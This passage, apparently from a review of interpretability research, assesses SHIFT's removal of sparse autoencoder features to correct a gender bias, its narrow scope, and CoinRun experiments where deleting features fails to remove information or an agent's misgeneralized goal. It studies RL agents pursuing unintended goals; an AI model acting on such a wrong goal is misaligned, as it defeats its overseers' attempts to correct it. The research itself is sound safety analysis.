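The rows for neurons are the best evidence that the sparse features themselves mattered. The researchers could interpret essentially none of the neurons, so they gave up on choosing them by hand. Even when they used the test labels to choose, removing neurons worked much less well than removing sparse features. Smith and colleagues had found that sparse features made poor inputs for detecting harmful requests in new forms. But the benefit in SHIFT comes from a person's judgement about which features ought to matter, information that the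 training data lacked.

The demonstration is narrow, however, covering only two professions, one very familiar bias and a model with 70 million weights, which was tiny even in 2024. Marks and colleagues stress that the method doesn't require knowing the unintended cue in advance, but they had designed the data around gender and knew what to expect. Someone new to the task might be less sure which 55 features to delete. The SAEs also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variance in the model's activations, and nobody can inspect what they missed.

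*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the repair with SAEs specialized for the subject matter and reported a further improvement. However, it selected features automatically using balanced data instead of human judgement. This is a reasonable way to compare SAEs, but it adds no evidence about how well people choose features, and someone who has balanced data could train on it directly.

Deleting a feature also doesn't guarantee that the network loses the information. The researchers who proposed the diversity hypothesis edited their CoinRun network to make it blind to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed, so the edit was precise. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited network, it failed on 32.20% of levels. The edited network evidently still had other ways of detecting them.

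An agent with a wrong goal may have no feature that can be deleted to repair it. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents, the critic assigned high value to the wall, so someone who inspected it might have tried to repair the agent by removing the wall from its representation. But the actor went straight through the wall and kept moving right. An agent can have a habit of moving right without representing the goal, so this edit would probably have left that habit in place.
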